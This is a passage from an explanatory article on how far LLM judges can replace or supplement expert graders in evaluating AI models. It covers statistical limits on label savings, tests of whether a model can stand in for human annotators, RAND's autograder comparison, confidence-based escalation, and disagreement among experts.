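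The limit of two assumes that the experts grade a random sample and that the correction remains unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are for the model in question. Jain and colleagues' regression can save more labels because it relies on those rates carrying over from other models. The limit also assumes that the judge is no more accurate than the model, meaning that it agrees with the correct verdicts at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. That is plausible when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If checking is much easier, as with a legal citation that anyone can look up, a judge may save many more labels. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

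In a pairwise contest, the model's score is its win rate. Two equal competitors each win 50% of the time, and almost any judge agrees with experts more often than that, so the limit of two doesn't apply. The formula with ρ still does. If the judge doesn't lean towards either competitor, ρ is twice the rate of agreement minus 1:

| Judge's agreement with experts | What one expert grade can count for |
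|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 |
| 85% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the gain for real judges. When GPT-4 judged the chatbots in MT-Bench, the gain came close to two in some cases but never reached it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when the strongest models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's confidence instead of its verdict helped a little. These judges are from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is likely to remain relevant for the newest judges because stronger judges usually have stronger models to evaluate.

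### Whether a model can replace a grader

Some evaluators want to know whether a model can replace their paid graders, rather than how to correct an average. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a rule for deciding this. At least three people and the model grade the same 50 to 100 items. The model passes if it does at least as well as the people it would replace, allowing for its lower cost. A related measure is the probability that the model's grade is as good as or better than that of a randomly chosen person, for example because it is closer to the majority. If three lawyers choose memos B, B and A, a model that chooses B does better than the third lawyer.

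This standard is more realistic than perfect agreement, which human graders don't reach either. Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four ways of prompting, and at least one combination passed on nine of the ten datasets. This is a generous way to count, since each dataset had up to 24 combinations. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to projects in which different people grade different items, as is common when each task needs its own specialist. It replaces one of the human grades for each item with the model's and checks that agreement doesn't fall too much. Models passed in about half of the setups, depending mainly on the task.

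Passing either test supports replacing one grader with the model, but not replacing all of them with copies of it. The copies would repeat each other's mistakes, and no human grader would be left to outvote them. The tests also can't detect a bias that the model shares with the human graders, such as a preference for longer memos.

### RAND's comparison with expert scores

The research organisation RAND compared model graders with experts and with the cheaper human graders an evaluator might hire instead. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had five models use rubrics to score school essays, biology answers, logs of AI agents ordering DNA, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. They measured each model's average distance from the expert score as a share of the scoring scale. They didn't test pairwise grading or correct the models' scores.

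For biology answers, GPT-4.1 with a plain rubric was off by 12.0% and three non-experts by 18.7%. For essays, the model was off by 13.4% and the non-experts by 15.9%. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage was statistically significant for essays but not for biology. The accuracy comparison uses only three non-experts per subject, which is a very small sample, but the model was more than a thousand times cheaper.

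RAND also tried to improve the graders' prompts with artificial examples. GPT-4.1 wrote answers intended to earn a particular score, another OpenAI model scored them, and the software kept only those on which the two models agreed. An expert then checked the scores. Tuning GPT-4.1's prompt on these examples raised its error on replies to harmful requests from 9.8% to 46.9%. The examples were a poor substitute for expert grades on real outputs, and Dev and colleagues suspect this is because they didn't resemble real answers.

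The study's error figures can't be used alone to correct a grader's scores, because they show the average size of its errors but not their direction. A grader that is always 10% too generous has the same average error as one that is 10% too generous half the time and 10% too harsh the other half. An evaluator should subtract the error from the first grader's average score but not from the second's, where the errors cancel out.

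### Passing on the uncertain pairs

An evaluator can also use experts only for pairs on which the model judge has low confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that starts with a cheap judge and passes a pair to a stronger one if the cheap judge's confidence is too low. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. An evaluator could extend this system by sending those remaining pairs to experts.

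Models tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are, so Jung and colleagues measured the judge's confidence by how much its verdicts agreed across several prompts. They prompted it up to five times, each time with a different set of example verdicts, to imitate different human graders. They then used 500 pairs with human verdicts to choose the confidence cut-off, starting with a very strict one and loosening it step by step until they could no longer be 90% sure of meeting the target for agreement with people.

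On Chatbot Arena pairs, GPT-4 alone matched the human verdict about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement with humans, the system gave a verdict on 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 gave 17.5% of those verdicts, and two cheaper models gave the rest. The pairs without a verdict were also harder for people, with an average of 82% of human graders siding with the majority, compared with 90% on the other pairs.

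An evaluator with 2,000 such pairs would send about 740 to experts, in addition to the 500 that set the cut-off. That saves about 38% of the expert work, and the saving would approach 63% on a much larger set. Leaving out the uncertain pairs would save more expert work but could distort the results. If a model wins 80% of the clear pairs and 50% of the uncertain ones, its real win rate is about 69%, but the measured rate would be 80%.

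The guarantee also covers only how often the accepted verdicts match human ones. Up to 15% can be wrong, and those errors could all favour the same model. Ranking models with Jung and colleagues' method therefore requires a further check. Experts could grade a random sample of the confident verdicts as well, so the evaluator could subtract the judge's average error on them.

### When the experts disagree

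All these methods treat the expert's verdict as the standard, but in GDPval two experts agreed only 70.8% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to say whether the corrected win rate estimates the verdicts of single experts or of a panel's majority, and how large the panel is. Suppose that on every pair, 60% of experts would prefer the model's memo. The model's true win rate is then 60% if one randomly chosen expert judges each pair, 65% if the majority of three decides, and 100% if the majority of a very large group decides.

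Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Jung and colleagues use the majority verdict when they have several human verdicts. Dev and colleagues averaged three experts' scores for the biology answers but had only one expert's score for each DNA-ordering log. A single score includes that expert's error, so part of a judge's apparent error on the logs may be the expert's.

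Disagreement among experts also limits how many expert grades a judge can save. If both sides win equally often, 200 expert grades combined with a judge that matches experts as often as they match each other, 70.8% of the time, would give an estimate at most as precise as about 240 expert grades alone. Under the assumptions used earlier for GDPval, even a perfect judge would match a single expert only about 82% of the time, which would raise the equivalent to about 340 grades. As with LLM judges, one expert grade on each of many pairs usually gives a more precise average than three grades on each of a third as many pairs, though a few pairs still need two or more experts to measure disagreement.

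The correction also depends on which experts are chosen. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions by European executives, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. If the experts in a sample all like polished slides, the correction will move the judge's score towards that taste, and the confidence interval won't show it. An evaluator could test for this by having a second group, such as the clients who would receive the work, grade some of the same pairs.
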